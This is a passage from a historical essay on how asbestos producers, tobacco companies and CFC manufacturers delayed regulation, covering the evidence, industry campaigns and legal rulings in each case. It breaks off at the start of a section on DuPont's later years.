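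The evidence on cancer built up more slowly. The epidemiologist Richard Doll traced it in a 1975 lecture, *Pott and the prospects for prevention*. In 1935, two American doctors found lung cancer during the autopsy of a man with severe asbestosis, but hardly anyone noticed. In 1949, the British researcher Merewether reported lung cancer in 31 of 235 autopsies of people with asbestosis (13.2%). Among 6,884 people with silicosis, another disease of dust-scarred lungs, the figure was 1.3%, so scarring alone was an unlikely explanation. But autopsied patients may not resemble other workers. Doll's own 1955 study avoided this problem by following men heavily exposed in one factory, who died of lung cancer at ten times the normal rate.

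Mesothelioma came to attention through the patients of a doctor named Sleggs in Kimberley, South Africa. Some had fluid around their lungs that did not respond to tuberculosis drugs, and all of those patients had come to the hospital from the same direction. Biopsies revealed mesothelioma. By 1960, researchers had described 33 cases, all but one in people exposed to crocidolite, or blue asbestos, from the mines of the north-west Cape. Several of these people had lived near a mine but never worked in one.

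Irving Selikoff, a New York physician, then studied 632 insulation workers. In 1964, he reported 45 deaths from lung cancer, where 6.6 were expected. He also reported 12 deaths from asbestosis and four from mesothelioma. These men fitted finished products on building sites, where factory fans and enclosures were hard to use, so producers could no longer treat asbestos disease as a problem of a few dusty textile mills.

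### Why latency made doubt easy

A 1978 US government advisory to doctors put the latency of asbestos-related disease, the time between exposure and disease, at 15 to 35 years or more. *Mortality from mesothelioma of the pleura during 1968-78 in England and Wales* records deaths among women who had made gas masks in Britain around the Second World War.

Asbestosis takes years to develop, so a survey of current workers consists largely of people who have not yet had time to fall ill. In 1938, the US Public Health Service proposed a limit of five million dust particles per cubic foot of air, below which it expected no new cases of asbestosis. Most of the workers it studied to set the limit had been in the job for less than five years, and only 66 of them, or 12%, for more than ten. Three workers had developed asbestosis at dust levels below the limit. The researchers called the limit tentative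 "until better data are available", but American officials and advisory bodies relied on it for about 30 years.

A wartime survey of four naval shipyards repeated the mistake of judging safety from men who mostly had less than five years' exposure. It found three cases of asbestosis among pipe coverers, all with heavier exposure, and concluded that the work was safe below the limit.

A company could get these results without falsifying anything. It could cite an official limit drawn up by government scientists and truthfully report that few of its current employees were sick. By the time cancers appeared, the workers might have changed employers and the factory installed better ventilation. Many workers had also smoked, which greatly increases the risk of lung cancer from asbestos and gave manufacturers something else to blame.

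Latency also weakens the political case for acting. The Collegium Ramazzini, an international society of occupational health scientists, warned that deaths would not fall noticeably for at least 20 years even if all use stopped immediately. A government that bans asbestos therefore bears the economic costs decades before its successors get credit for the fall in deaths.

### Chrysotile and "controlled use"

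Selikoff led a conference on asbestos at the New York Academy of Sciences in 1964, which *Asbestos-Related Disorders in Germany* describes as changing the course of the debate. Lemen and Landrigan report that industry representatives at an academy conference on the subject agreed that only ending the use of asbestos would prevent the cancers it caused. But the industry later argued in public that chrysotile, or white asbestos, is safe if employers control the dust.

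This position combines two claims. One is that chrysotile is less dangerous than other kinds of asbestos, such as the crocidolite behind the South African cases. But a less dangerous fibre can still cause cancer. In 1976, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US government research body, concluded that every type of asbestos causes cancer and found no evidence of a safe level. Before banning chrysotile in 2024, the EPA also concluded that it causes mesothelioma and cancers of the lung, larynx and ovary.

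The other claim is that workplaces will control the dust. In 1975, NIOSH reported peaks of up to 37.3 fibres per millilitre of air near mechanics servicing truck brakes, when the American limit for a working day was an average of 5. Strict control was unlikely in places like garages. Nearly two-thirds of exposed American workers were in workplaces too small for federal inspection, and some took fibres home on their clothes. A well-run plant might control its own dust, but that does not protect the mechanics who later file down the brake linings it makes.

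Baur, Soskolne and Bero (2019), in *How can the integrity of occupational and environmental health research be maintained*, accuse asbestos companies and their insurers of influencing research for almost a century and hiring credible consultants to question the harm. They also say that promoting "safe use" kept chrysotile asbestos off the list of the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals. They do not trace payments to particular studies of chrysotile, so their paper cannot show how much of the favourable research the industry bought.

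Experts who testify for asbestos plaintiffs have financial interests too. *The EPA’s March to Ban Asbestos*, a 2020 article by defence lawyers, objected that the EPA's reviewers included three people who testified for plaintiffs and nobody who testified for defendants. The complaint about the panel is fair, but it does little to weaken the finding on chrysotile, because NIOSH had reached the same view more than 40 years earlier.

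### Ten years to write a ban

American regulators first tried to limit exposure at work. In 1971, the new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) set a limit of 12 fibres per millilitre. The director of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) objected, and the main union federation, the AFL-CIO, used a report from Selikoff's group to petition for a stricter rule. OSHA cut the limit to 5 that December. In 1975, it proposed 0.5, but dropped the plan after industry lobbying and objections from six members of Congress. The following year, NIOSH recommended 0.1, the lowest level that ordinary instruments could measure, and said that only a ban could fully prevent the cancers caused by asbestos. OSHA did not adopt 0.1 until the 1990s.

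The EPA had a stronger power under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which let it ban a chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk". It announced in October 1979 that it was considering rules on asbestos, and issued the ban in July 1989. Rothschild (2023), in *Unreasonable Risk*, used the agency's archives to show that nearly seven of those ten years were spent on things other than the science, though people often attribute the delay to its difficulty.

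| Period | What held up the ban | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1981–83 | The EPA sought a voluntary phase-out | President Reagan's appointees |
| 1984–86 | The White House budget office would not release the draft rules | The budget office, after lobbying by producers and Canada |
| 1986–89 | Hearings, public comment and redrafting | The law's procedures, a cautious EPA and producers' demands |

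The second delay is the one the producers did most to cause. In 1984, the EPA sent its draft rules to the Office of Management and Budget, which was supposed to finish its review in 60 days. The Asbestos Information Association, the manufacturers' trade group, lobbied the office privately, and the Canadian embassy soon did the same. The association argued that OSHA should handle the problem through workplace limits, and that the remaining risk would be smaller than risks workers already accepted. The budget office adopted the argument about OSHA and, that September, made clear that it did not intend to release the rules. It gave way only after a congressional investigation.

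Little of this was manufactured doubt in the strict sense. Lemen and Landrigan say the industry's main strategy is to create false controversy over settled science. In 1984, though, the association got further by disputing which agency should act and how much risk was acceptable. It also found a willing audience in the budget office, which already had a reputation for obstructing environmental rules.

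### The price of a cancer thirty years away

The budget office also demanded a cost-benefit analysis, in which latency again helped the producers. Economists usually *discount* future benefits, giving them less weight the further away they are. At the 10% annual rate the office suggested, preventing a death 30 years from now counts about 6% as much as preventing one today. At 3%, it counts about 41% as much. The EPA's staff did not want to discount lives or put a price on them.

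Officials compared the draft asbestos ban, which appeared to have a net cost of $2.3 billion, unfavourably with a later EPA rule on lead in petrol, which was expected to have net benefits of $34.7 billion. But Rothschild points out that the lead rule's measured health benefits would not have outweighed its costs without the money that unleaded petrol saved motorists on car maintenance.

The EPA then damaged its own case by leaving out most harm to the general public and some deaths among workers, although it had data on both. Rothschild calculated that including the omitted workers and members of the public in the 1984 analysis, and valuing each life at $3.7 million, would have produced benefits of $7.5 billion against costs of $5.8 billion at a 3% discount rate. At 10%, the ban's costs would still have exceeded its benefits, by $1.9 billion to $1.4 billion. This is a reconstruction made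 decades later, and some of Rothschild's other estimates use exposure figures that the National Academy of Sciences had warned were not definitive. Still, it shows that the EPA could have made a much better argument with what it knew.

The delay made the ban look less worthwhile. While the rules were delayed, OSHA tightened its exposure limits and several asbestos products left the market, so a ban would prevent fewer cancers. The EPA's estimate of the cases a ban would prevent fell from more than 2,000 in 1984 to about 1,000 in 1986 and at most 202 in 1989, at a cost of about $450 million.

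### *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*

*A Hard Look at A Soft Analysis* (Wecker, 1994) reports that the 1989 rule would have removed about 94% of asbestos products in three stages. The manufacturers' association sued within six weeks. Its press release, *Asbestos Industry Files Petition to Review EPA Ban* (1989), called the policy unfounded. Canada, Quebec, a Canadian mining company and a Canadian steelworkers' union also had lawyers in the case.

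On 18 October 1991, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the ban. The opinion by Judge Jerry Smith (1991), in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. The Environmental Protection Agency*, turned on a phrase in the statute that told the EPA to use the "least burdensome" adequate measure. The court read this as requiring the agency to:

1. work out how many lives milder measures, such as warning labels or limits on quantity, would save, and at what cost
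2. show that none of them would reduce the risk enough
3. only then justify a ban, without relying mainly on benefits that it had not put into numbers

The EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing, and it had counted very few lives. Rothschild thinks the court was right about those faults but too ready to believe the industry's claims about substitutes and about how carcinogenic asbestos was. The third requirement was also much harder to meet for other chemicals. The EPA could have counted more of the victims of asbestos because the relationship between dose and cancer is unusually clear, but many substances have no such data.

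In *Ethyl*, the judges let the EPA act on leaded petrol without proof of injury. In the asbestos case, the agency had abundant proof of injury but still lost. It now had to show that no measure milder than a ban would be enough, a rule under which a producer can win without disputing the science.

The court sent the matter back to the EPA, which could have repaired its analysis and tried again but never did. The EPA also didn't try to ban any other chemical already on the market under the same provision before Congress rewrote the law in 2016. The lawsuit started this period of inaction, but the EPA and Congress share responsibility for how long it lasted.

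### The 2024 ban

The revised law stopped the EPA from considering cost when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable. In March 2024, the agency banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, chiefly in making chlorine. Chemical companies sued because they thought the rule went too far, and the United Steelworkers and a group of health organisations, doctors and firefighters sued because they thought it was too weak.

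All the challengers lost on 19 November 2026. Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, held for the same Fifth Circuit that none of them had properly shown standing, the legal right to bring the case. The court did not decide whether the ban was lawful. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, notes that the rule survives as written but still does not cover asbestos already in buildings. Similar rules are still vulnerable. Bergeson (2026), in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*, reports that the Fifth Circuit had struck down the EPA's rule on the solvent methylene chloride two months earlier.

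Americans had nearly stopped using asbestos by the time it was banned in 2024. They used more than 700,000 tons a year in the 1960s and 1970s, 14,600 tons in 2000 and a few hundred tons in 2015. Lawsuits by sick workers, partial bans and better substitutes caused most of the decline. Wecker suggests that the 1989 rule helped even though it failed, because manufacturers who expected a ban had already begun to switch. The delay between the 1991 ruling and the 2024 ban therefore caused fewer deaths than it would have if use had continued at its peak.

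Past exposure still kills many people. Lemen and Landrigan put American deaths at 12,000 to 15,000 a year, while Rothschild cites a global health database that gives more than 40,000.

### What else slowed the correction

Asbestos was useful, especially in war. Navies insulated their ships' pipes and turbines with it, and the United States needed ships quickly. Philip Drinker, a health consultant to the US Maritime Commission, wrote that "we must condone practices that we would not accept in peacetime". Wartime need explains the leniency of the early 1940s, but not why the exposure limit stayed the same for two decades after the war.

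Producers had a better argument for using asbestos in fire protection and brakes. Asbestos insulation prevented burns and fires, and the budget office claimed in the 1980s that replacing asbestos in brakes could cause more deaths from car crashes than it would prevent from cancer. Regulators had to take that possibility seriously until substitutes had proved adequate. By 1994, according to Wecker, suitable substitutes existed for most uses.

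Government scientists were also slow to respond to the cancer evidence. Herbert Stokinger of the Public Health Service, who sat on the committee that recommended American workplace limits, called them "nothing but educated guesses" in 1956 and proposed a large extra safety margin for carcinogens. After becoming the committee's chairman in 1962, he dropped that position on asbestos. The committee did not lower its asbestos limit until 1968.

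The workers had little power to make employers protect them. Before 1970, their protection depended on rules that varied by state, and in the 1930s one accepted way to control dust disease was to hire only the fittest people and remove those who became ill. OSHA quickly cut the exposure limit in 1971, which suggests that organised workers with good data could have won protection earlier if there had been a national regulator.

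Some governments also profited from asbestos, and unlike private shareholders, they could use diplomats to protect their investments. Quebec owned a considerable stake in asbestos companies when Canadian diplomats were lobbying against the American ban. Canada later reversed its position and moved to ban asbestos by 2018, as *Deregulating Safety* describes.

### The four dates

Asbestosis and cancer need separate dates. These are for the United States, although the strongest early evidence came from Britain.

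| | Asbestosis | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | 1918 | 1935 |
| Strong independent evidence | 1930 | 1955 |
| First binding control | By 1942, in several states | 1971 |
| Full correction | 2024 for new chrysotile products; not reached for old buildings | The same |

Counting only evidence from American workers would move the second date for cancer to 1964 and shorten the wait for a binding control from 16 years to seven. The last interval is the longest, at 53 years for cancer. The producers' influence is also easiest to document in that interval, because it includes the dropped limit of 1975, the stalled rules of 1984 and the lawsuit of 1989.

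## Cigarettes

From 1954 until the late 1990s, cigarette makers told the public that nobody had proved smoking caused lung cancer. They disputed the science, whereas asbestos producers delayed the American ban largely by arguing about which agency should act and how much risk was acceptable. Lawsuits later forced the cigarette makers to hand over their internal papers, so historians know their campaign unusually well.

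### The studies of 1950

Recorded lung cancer deaths in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Better diagnosis explained some of the rise, but doctors also suspected tarred roads, car exhaust and tobacco. Thun reports in *When truth is unwelcome* that Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, both smokers, thought roads and exhaust were more likely causes than tobacco when they began to investigate.

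In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, Doll and Hill (1950) reported a case–control study, in which researchers ask people who have a disease, and similar people who don't, about their past. They matched each of 709 lung cancer patients from 20 London hospitals with a patient of the same sex and age group who did not have cancer. Ernest Wynder, a medical student, and the surgeon Evarts Graham had published a similar American study four months earlier, with 605 men in the main lung cancer group.

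| | Men with lung cancer | Other male patients |
|---|---|---|
| London: non-smokers | 0.3% | 4.2% |
| London: smokers who had 25 or more a day | 26.0% | 13.5% |
| United States: non-smokers | 1.3% | 14.6% |
| United States: more than 20 a day | 51.2% | 19.1% |

In the London study, 647 of the men with lung cancer smoked and 2 did not, a ratio of about 323 to one. Among the other men, 622 smoked and 27 did not, a ratio of about 23 to one. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 14, which is roughly how many times more likely a smoker was to get the disease than a non-smoker. Thun gives the same figure, and nearly 7 for the American study, and considers both too high to dismiss as bias. The 14 is imprecise because it depends on only two non-smokers with cancer. The steady rise in risk with the number of cigarettes smoked is stronger evidence.

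Doll and Hill's interviewers nearly always knew who had been diagnosed with lung cancer, so they might have pressed those patients harder about smoking. Doll and Hill could test this because 209 of the people interviewed had been wrongly diagnosed with the disease. Those 209 reported smoking about as much as the other people without lung cancer.

Doll and Hill could not explain why lung cancer patients were slightly less likely than the others to say that they inhaled (61.6% against 67.2%).

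Researchers then recorded the smoking habits of large groups of people and tracked who died. In an American Cancer Society study by Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn, the annual death rate from lung cancer was 12.8 per 100,000 among men who had never smoked and 127.2 per 100,000 among men who smoked only cigarettes.

### Fisher's gene

R. A. Fisher, who had invented much of modern statistics, didn't believe that smoking caused lung cancer. In the late 1950s, he suggested that a gene might both make people want to smoke and make them prone to the disease. He pointed out that identical twins had more similar smoking habits than fraternal twins, and he emphasized Doll and Hill's odd result on inhaling. Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, had shown in 1946 that comparing hospital patients can produce associations that don't exist in the wider population. He also found it suspicious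 that smoking seemed to be associated with so many unrelated diseases.

Berkson's point about hospitals was a good reason to doubt the 1950 studies, but not Hammond and Horn's study, which did not draw its subjects from hospital wards. In 1959, the statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues answered Fisher with simple arithmetic. If smoking were harmless and a gene caused all the extra cancer, smokers could have at most *p*/*q* times the risk of non-smokers, where *p* is the share of smokers who carry the gene and *q* is the share of non-smokers who do. The ratio would reach *p*/*q* only if people without the gene never got the disease.

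In Hammond and Horn's study, smokers died of lung cancer at ten times the rate of non-smokers. For the gene to explain this difference, it would have to be at least ten times as common among smokers. If 10% of non-smokers carried it, every smoker would have to carry it, so the theory would fail if the figure were 15%. *Cigarette Smoking and Lung Cancer* quotes the 1959 reply that "no such agent has been found or suggested". The gene would also have to correlate with the number of cigarettes a person smoked.

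Fisher smoked a pipe and was a paid adviser to British tobacco manufacturers. But he had argued for decades that randomised experiments were the best way to establish a cause, and nobody could randomly assign people to smoke. His objection was probably sincere, and the tobacco companies did not need to invent it. They kept repeating versions of it long after Cornfield's group had answered it.

### The plan of December 1953

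In late 1953, Wynder, Graham and Adele Croninger reported that painting cigarette tar on the skin of mice produced tumours in about half of them. That December, the heads of most of the big American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They turned to Hill & Knowlton, which Brandt's *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* describes as an already highly influential public relations firm. Its founder, John Hill, persuaded the executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the strategy was to amplify the sceptics, partly by paying for research.

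On 4 January 1954, the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said they believed their products were not injurious, and called people's health "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They promised to cooperate closely with public health officials and announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, a new body to fund research into "all phases of tobacco use and health".

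An honest scientist could have agreed in January 1954 that the case was unproven, since the first results from large follow-up studies came out later that year. The promises are harder to excuse, because the companies never put health before sales and kept calling the question open after the evidence had settled it.

### How sound research served delay

The committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, paid scientists at respected universities. Much of their work was good, but it was still useful to the companies. Bero points out in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* that studies have found no consistent link between industry sponsorship and poor methods. Sponsors can influence the outcome in other ways, such as choosing the question or deciding whether to publish the results.

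Bero records that law firms working for tobacco companies paid for projects on genetic factors in lung disease and on the effects of stress and low-protein diets. A study of whether lung disease runs in families may be well designed, honestly reported and correct, but it cannot show that cigarettes cause cancer, because it does not test whether they do. If a sponsor funds many such studies, lung cancer starts to look like a disease with many possible causes. Each new grant also supports the claim that scientists are still looking for the cause.

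The flaw is in the inference from the whole collection. A gene that raises the risk of lung cancer does nothing to make cigarettes safer, and may make them more dangerous to the people who carry it. A journal referee who checked the studies one at a time would find nothing wrong with them. (Philosophers have since simulated how this strategy misleads people who reason well.)

The first director of the committee's science programme, Clarence Cook Little, was a geneticist who believed that heredity largely explained cancer. He probably needed no instructions to favour research on heredity. A sponsor that wants such research can hire someone who already thinks it is the most promising subject.

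### What the companies knew

In February 1953, months before the Plaza meeting, the R. J. Reynolds chemist Claude Teague reviewed the published research for the company and wrote that the clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. In 1958, three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured American laboratories and companies and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer.

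The industry's public statements about addiction also contradicted its internal ones. Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote in 1963 that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

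The most famous of these papers is a 1969 Brown & Williamson marketing proposal. Its writer stated that "doubt is our product" because it was "the best means of competing with the 'body of fact'" in the public's mind. The purpose is plain, but the proposal is weaker evidence of what the writer knew, since the writer also claimed that people in the business recognised a real controversy and wanted the public to hear about it. Teague's review and the 1958 trip report are better evidence on that point. Together, the documents show that company scientists accepted much of the evidence while their colleagues in marketing planned to make it look disputed.

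### Hirayama's study

Smokers can in principle choose to take a risk, but their families and workmates can't. Evidence that smoke harmed bystanders would justify banning smoking in offices and restaurants. In 1978, the polling firm Roper advised the industry that its long-term "antidote" was credible medical evidence that passive smoking was harmless.

In 1981, the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama reported that the non-smoking wives of heavy smokers had up to twice the lung cancer risk of non-smokers' wives. The risk rose with the amount the husband smoked.

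There was a reasonable objection. Smokers tend to marry smokers, and some wives might have hidden their own habit from the researchers. Their cancers would then look like the effect of their husbands' cigarettes. The industry decided to produce a Japanese study that showed this. Hong and Bero, in *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study*, reconstructed what happened from company files:

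- Two Japanese scientists, Eiji Yano and Jun Kagawa, applied for money to the Center for Indoor Air Research, which the tobacco companies funded.
- Philip Morris executives discussed using the centre as a cover to "hide" the industry's involvement, but the companies then paid for the study themselves.
- Industry officials edited the proposal and labelled it a confidential legal document, which protected it from disclosure in court.
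- Chris Proctor of British American Tobacco directed the study behind the scenes, and the law firm Covington and Burling received $30,000 to manage it.
- The first draft of the paper named only the two Japanese scientists as authors. By the third, the only author was Peter Lee, a British consultant to the industry.

The published paper reported that urine tests contradicted 22 of the 106 women who said they had never smoked, and concluded that studies like Hirayama's had "little scientific basis". It disclosed money from "several companies of the tobacco industry" but did not mention Proctor, the tobacco company scientist who had run the study.

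The result on hidden smoking might be right despite the way the companies produced it. But one survey of Japanese wives could not overturn the findings from other countries. The US Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences had both concluded in 1986 that second-hand smoke causes disease. A large European study published in 1998 found a 16% higher lung cancer risk among smokers' spouses, an increase too small for that study alone to rule out chance. The conclusion about second-hand smoke depends on many studies with similar results, so a sponsor could easily make it look weak by attacking them one by one.

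### Measuring the funding effect

In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. The reviewers could all draw on much the same research, so different experiments could not account for any difference in their conclusions.

| Authors | Reviews | Concluded "not harmful" |
|---|---|---|
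| With tobacco industry ties | 31 | 29 (94%) |
| Without such ties | 75 | 10 (13%) |

Barnes and Bero then adjusted for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status. Industry ties were the only factor that predicted the conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88. The BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* misreported this as meaning that authors with ties were 88 times more likely to find no harm. The table shows that they were about seven times as likely. Odds ratios become much larger than ratios of probabilities when one group almost always reaches the same conclusion. The odds ratio is also imprecise, with a plausible range from 16 to more than 400.

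This is the clearest measurement of the funding effect in the tobacco case, but it cannot show how the effect arose. Money may have changed some authors' minds, or the companies may have picked authors who already doubted the harm. Either way, readers got a slanted account, and three-quarters of the reviews did not disclose who had paid for them.

### From a warning label to the FDA

The US Surgeon General's report of January 1964 made the government's position clear. Luther Terry, the Surgeon General, had let the tobacco industry veto nominees to the advisory committee that wrote the report, so the companies could not easily call it biased. The report drew on 25 case–control studies and on seven follow-up studies in which smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers, according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*.

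The committee rejected two studies by the American Tobacco Company that had found no extra deaths among its heavily smoking workers. The company had compared its employees with the general population, which includes people too ill to work, so the workers would have looked healthy even if smoking was killing some of them.

Congress responded in 1965 with a law that required a mild warning on cigarette packs from 1966. For several years, the law also stopped the Federal Trade Commission from requiring warnings in advertisements. Companies later cited the label in court as proof that smokers had known the risk. A ban on broadcast advertising followed in 1971.

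British ministers banned cigarette advertisements on television in 1965 but otherwise relied mainly on voluntary agreements for decades. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document prepared for a large British-based tobacco company. The document shows that companies knew such agreements didn't work and promoted them to head off binding rules.

In the United States, the biggest changes came through the courts. In 1998, the main companies settled with 46 states, agreeing to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to restrict their marketing. The settlement also closed the Council for Tobacco Research and, as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids notes, the Center for Indoor Air Research.

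The federal government sued separately under the racketeering law that prosecutors use against organised crime. In August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the major companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. She also found that this illegal "enterprise" was likely to continue, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence*. An appeals court had already barred her from taking the companies' past profits, so her main remedy was to make them publish corrective statements. The companies argued over the wording for so long that the first newspaper notices did not appear until November 2017.

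No federal agency could regulate cigarettes as a product until 2009. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000, by five votes to four, that Congress had never given it the power. Philip Morris supported the 2009 Tobacco Control Act, which gave the FDA that power. Its competitors complained that the Act's limits on marketing would protect the leading brand. The Act bars the FDA from banning all cigarettes or cutting their nicotine to zero.

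In January 2025, the FDA proposed lowering the nicotine in cigarettes to a level too low to sustain addiction. That same month, the incoming administration withdrew a proposed ban on menthol cigarettes. In Britain, ministers introduced legislation in November 2024 to stop shops from ever selling tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009. The oldest people in that group turn 18 in 2027. In 2026, people can still buy cigarettes from the age of 21 in the United States and 18 in Britain.

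### Habit, addiction and tax

In 1950, 80% of British men smoked (Kinlen, 2005, *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist*). Doctors smoked too, and Thun describes one of Graham's senior colleagues puffing on a cigarette while declaring that smoking did not cause lung cancer. Doll thought the habit was so common that people had stopped seeing it as a possible threat.

Many doctors also distrusted statistical evidence. Ernest Kennaway, a British cancer researcher, linked lung cancer to cigarettes in 1947, but *Medicine and the Public* explains that his work carried little weight because it relied on statistical correlations. American editors had similar doubts. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* hesitated over an early case–control study by Morton Levin and colleagues, and published it only when Wynder and Graham's larger study arrived. The industry did not cause these doubts, which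 explain much of the hesitation in the early 1950s but much less of it after 1964.

Addiction was a longer-lasting cause of delay. A steep rise in British tobacco duty in 1947 led many smokers to cut down sharply, but Doll and Hill noted that they often reversed those cuts, partly or completely, over the following months. Addicted smokers may also welcome any reason to think the evidence is uncertain. Companies did influence this cause of delay, since they knew nicotine was addictive and denied it.

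Governments earned a great deal from smokers too. In 1954, the British health minister, Iain Macleod, wrote to a Treasury colleague that "the Welfare State and much else is based on tobacco smoking". But tax revenue was not always a reason to delay action. A higher duty can bring in more money while persuading some people to quit, so a finance ministry can support an increase even if it would oppose a ban.

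### Archives that lawsuits opened

Without the documents released through lawsuits, much of this would be guesswork. A historian could have seen that the companies funded research and disputed the evidence, but honest doubters might have done the same. Whistle-blowers leaked the first large sets of documents in the mid-1990s, and a Minnesota lawsuit and the 1998 settlement then released millions more. The University of California, San Francisco, put them online in its Industry Documents Library. *Corporate Vectors of Chronic Disease* (Consortium of the Center to End Corporate Harm, 2026) reports that the library now holds more than 24 million documents from six industries.

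The library is too large for anyone to read in full. *INDRA* (Akselrad and Proctor, 2026) describes a search tool that combines it with other collections and uses Anthropic's language model Claude to answer questions about documents the researcher selects. A separate program checks every quotation against the scanned text, and labels mark claims that come from the model's general training.

Akselrad and Proctor studied the "College of Tobacco Knowledge", a series of 16 training conferences that the industry's trade association held between 1975 and 1988. Their search found 2,936 documents, which they narrowed to 430 for the first session. Speakers taught company staff and allies to say that statistics "cannot establish proof of a causal relationship". This was a cruder version of Fisher's objection, which Cornfield had replied to about two decades earlier.

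These archives have gaps. In 1986, a Brown & Williamson lawyer advised that its parent company's overseas laboratories should "cease producing information" that could help people suing it. Akselrad and Proctor warn that executives wrote some memos with a future court case in mind. Proctor has testified against cigarette companies. Tobacco companies may also look worse than companies in other industries partly because they had to release more of their papers.

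### The four dates

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | 1939 | 1947 |
| Strong independent evidence | 1954 | 1954 |
| First binding control | 1965, in force from 1966 | 1965 |
| Full correction | Not reached | Not reached |

The American surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey published their warning in 1939, and Kennaway's followed in Britain in 1947. German researchers had published case–control studies in 1939 and 1943, but *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* notes that English-speaking scientists rarely cited them until much later. The second date would be four years earlier for a reader who finds the 1950 studies convincing on their own.

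The first controls on cigarettes came 11 years after strong evidence of harm, a shorter delay than for lead paint or for cancer from asbestos. But those controls were only a small warning on the pack in the United States and an advertising ban in Britain, and more than 60 years later smoking is still a leading cause of death in both countries. Most American smokers first tried cigarettes before they were 18, and many of those who want to quit have failed repeatedly. These facts weaken the argument that correction is complete once adults know the risk and choose to smoke anyway.

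## CFCs and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers once used them in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974, two chemists warned that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The American company DuPont, the world's largest producer, disputed the warning and lobbied against controls. But it backed international limits in 1986, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. That was fourteen years after the warning, a short time compared with the other cases, so DuPont's reversal is useful evidence about what makes a company stop resisting.

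### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFCs began as a safety improvement. Thomas Midgley, who had earlier developed leaded petrol, led the work at General Motors that produced them around 1928. They replaced refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people. CFCs hardly react with anything, so they are neither flammable nor very toxic.

This stability also lets them reach the ozone layer. Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, described the process in *Nature* in June 1974:

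1. CFCs don't break down in the lower atmosphere or wash out in rain, so they drift slowly up into the stratosphere.
2. There, ultraviolet light from the sun splits them and frees chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom reacts with a molecule of ozone (O₃), producing chlorine monoxide (ClO) and ordinary oxygen (O₂).
4. The chlorine monoxide reacts with a loose oxygen atom. This makes another molecule of ordinary oxygen and frees the chlorine to repeat step 3.

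One chlorine atom can destroy up to 100,000 ozone molecules before it ends up in a more stable compound. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts.

The damage also lags behind the emissions. Lubkin (1975), in *Fluorocarbons and the stratosphere*, reported calculations that ozone would keep falling for ten years or more after emissions stopped. Rowland expected an eventual loss of 7–13% if emissions continued at the 1972 rate. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences warned that waiting to measure the loss directly would make it too late to prevent greater loss.

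### A promise with a condition

On 30 June 1975, DuPont took out an almost full-page advertisement in the *New York Times*. The company said it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone. It added that no experimental evidence yet supported the theory, and that waiting the three years needed for proper research would do no significant harm. Robert Kehoe had made much the same promise about leaded petrol in 1925.

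Unlike the lead industry, the CFC producers did not control the research. Lubkin reported that 19 companies would commit $1–1.2 million to research by the end of 1975, while federal agencies were spending $14.2 million in a single year. The companies' money also paid for measurements of chlorine compounds in the stratosphere, which could have confirmed the theory.

DuPont used the research mainly as a reason to wait. It tried to persuade Congress and regulators to hold off for two or three years (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). It also warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. The company's chairman called the theory "a load of rubbish", according to a trade magazine cited in *Du Pont*, a hostile report by Greenpeace.

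Companies that bought CFCs acted sooner than those that made them. SC Johnson, then known as Johnson Wax, dropped CFCs from its sprays in 1975, although by its account an industry executive urged it to wait for a longer study. CFC emissions from American aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to the EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products* (1978).

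The National Academy of Sciences supported the theory in September 1976, and in 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs as propellants in all but essential sprays. The EPA (1993) estimated that the ban cut CFC use in aerosols by about 95% and total American CFC consumption by nearly half. The ban was an easy step because manufacturers could switch to other gases or to pumps.

### The quiet years

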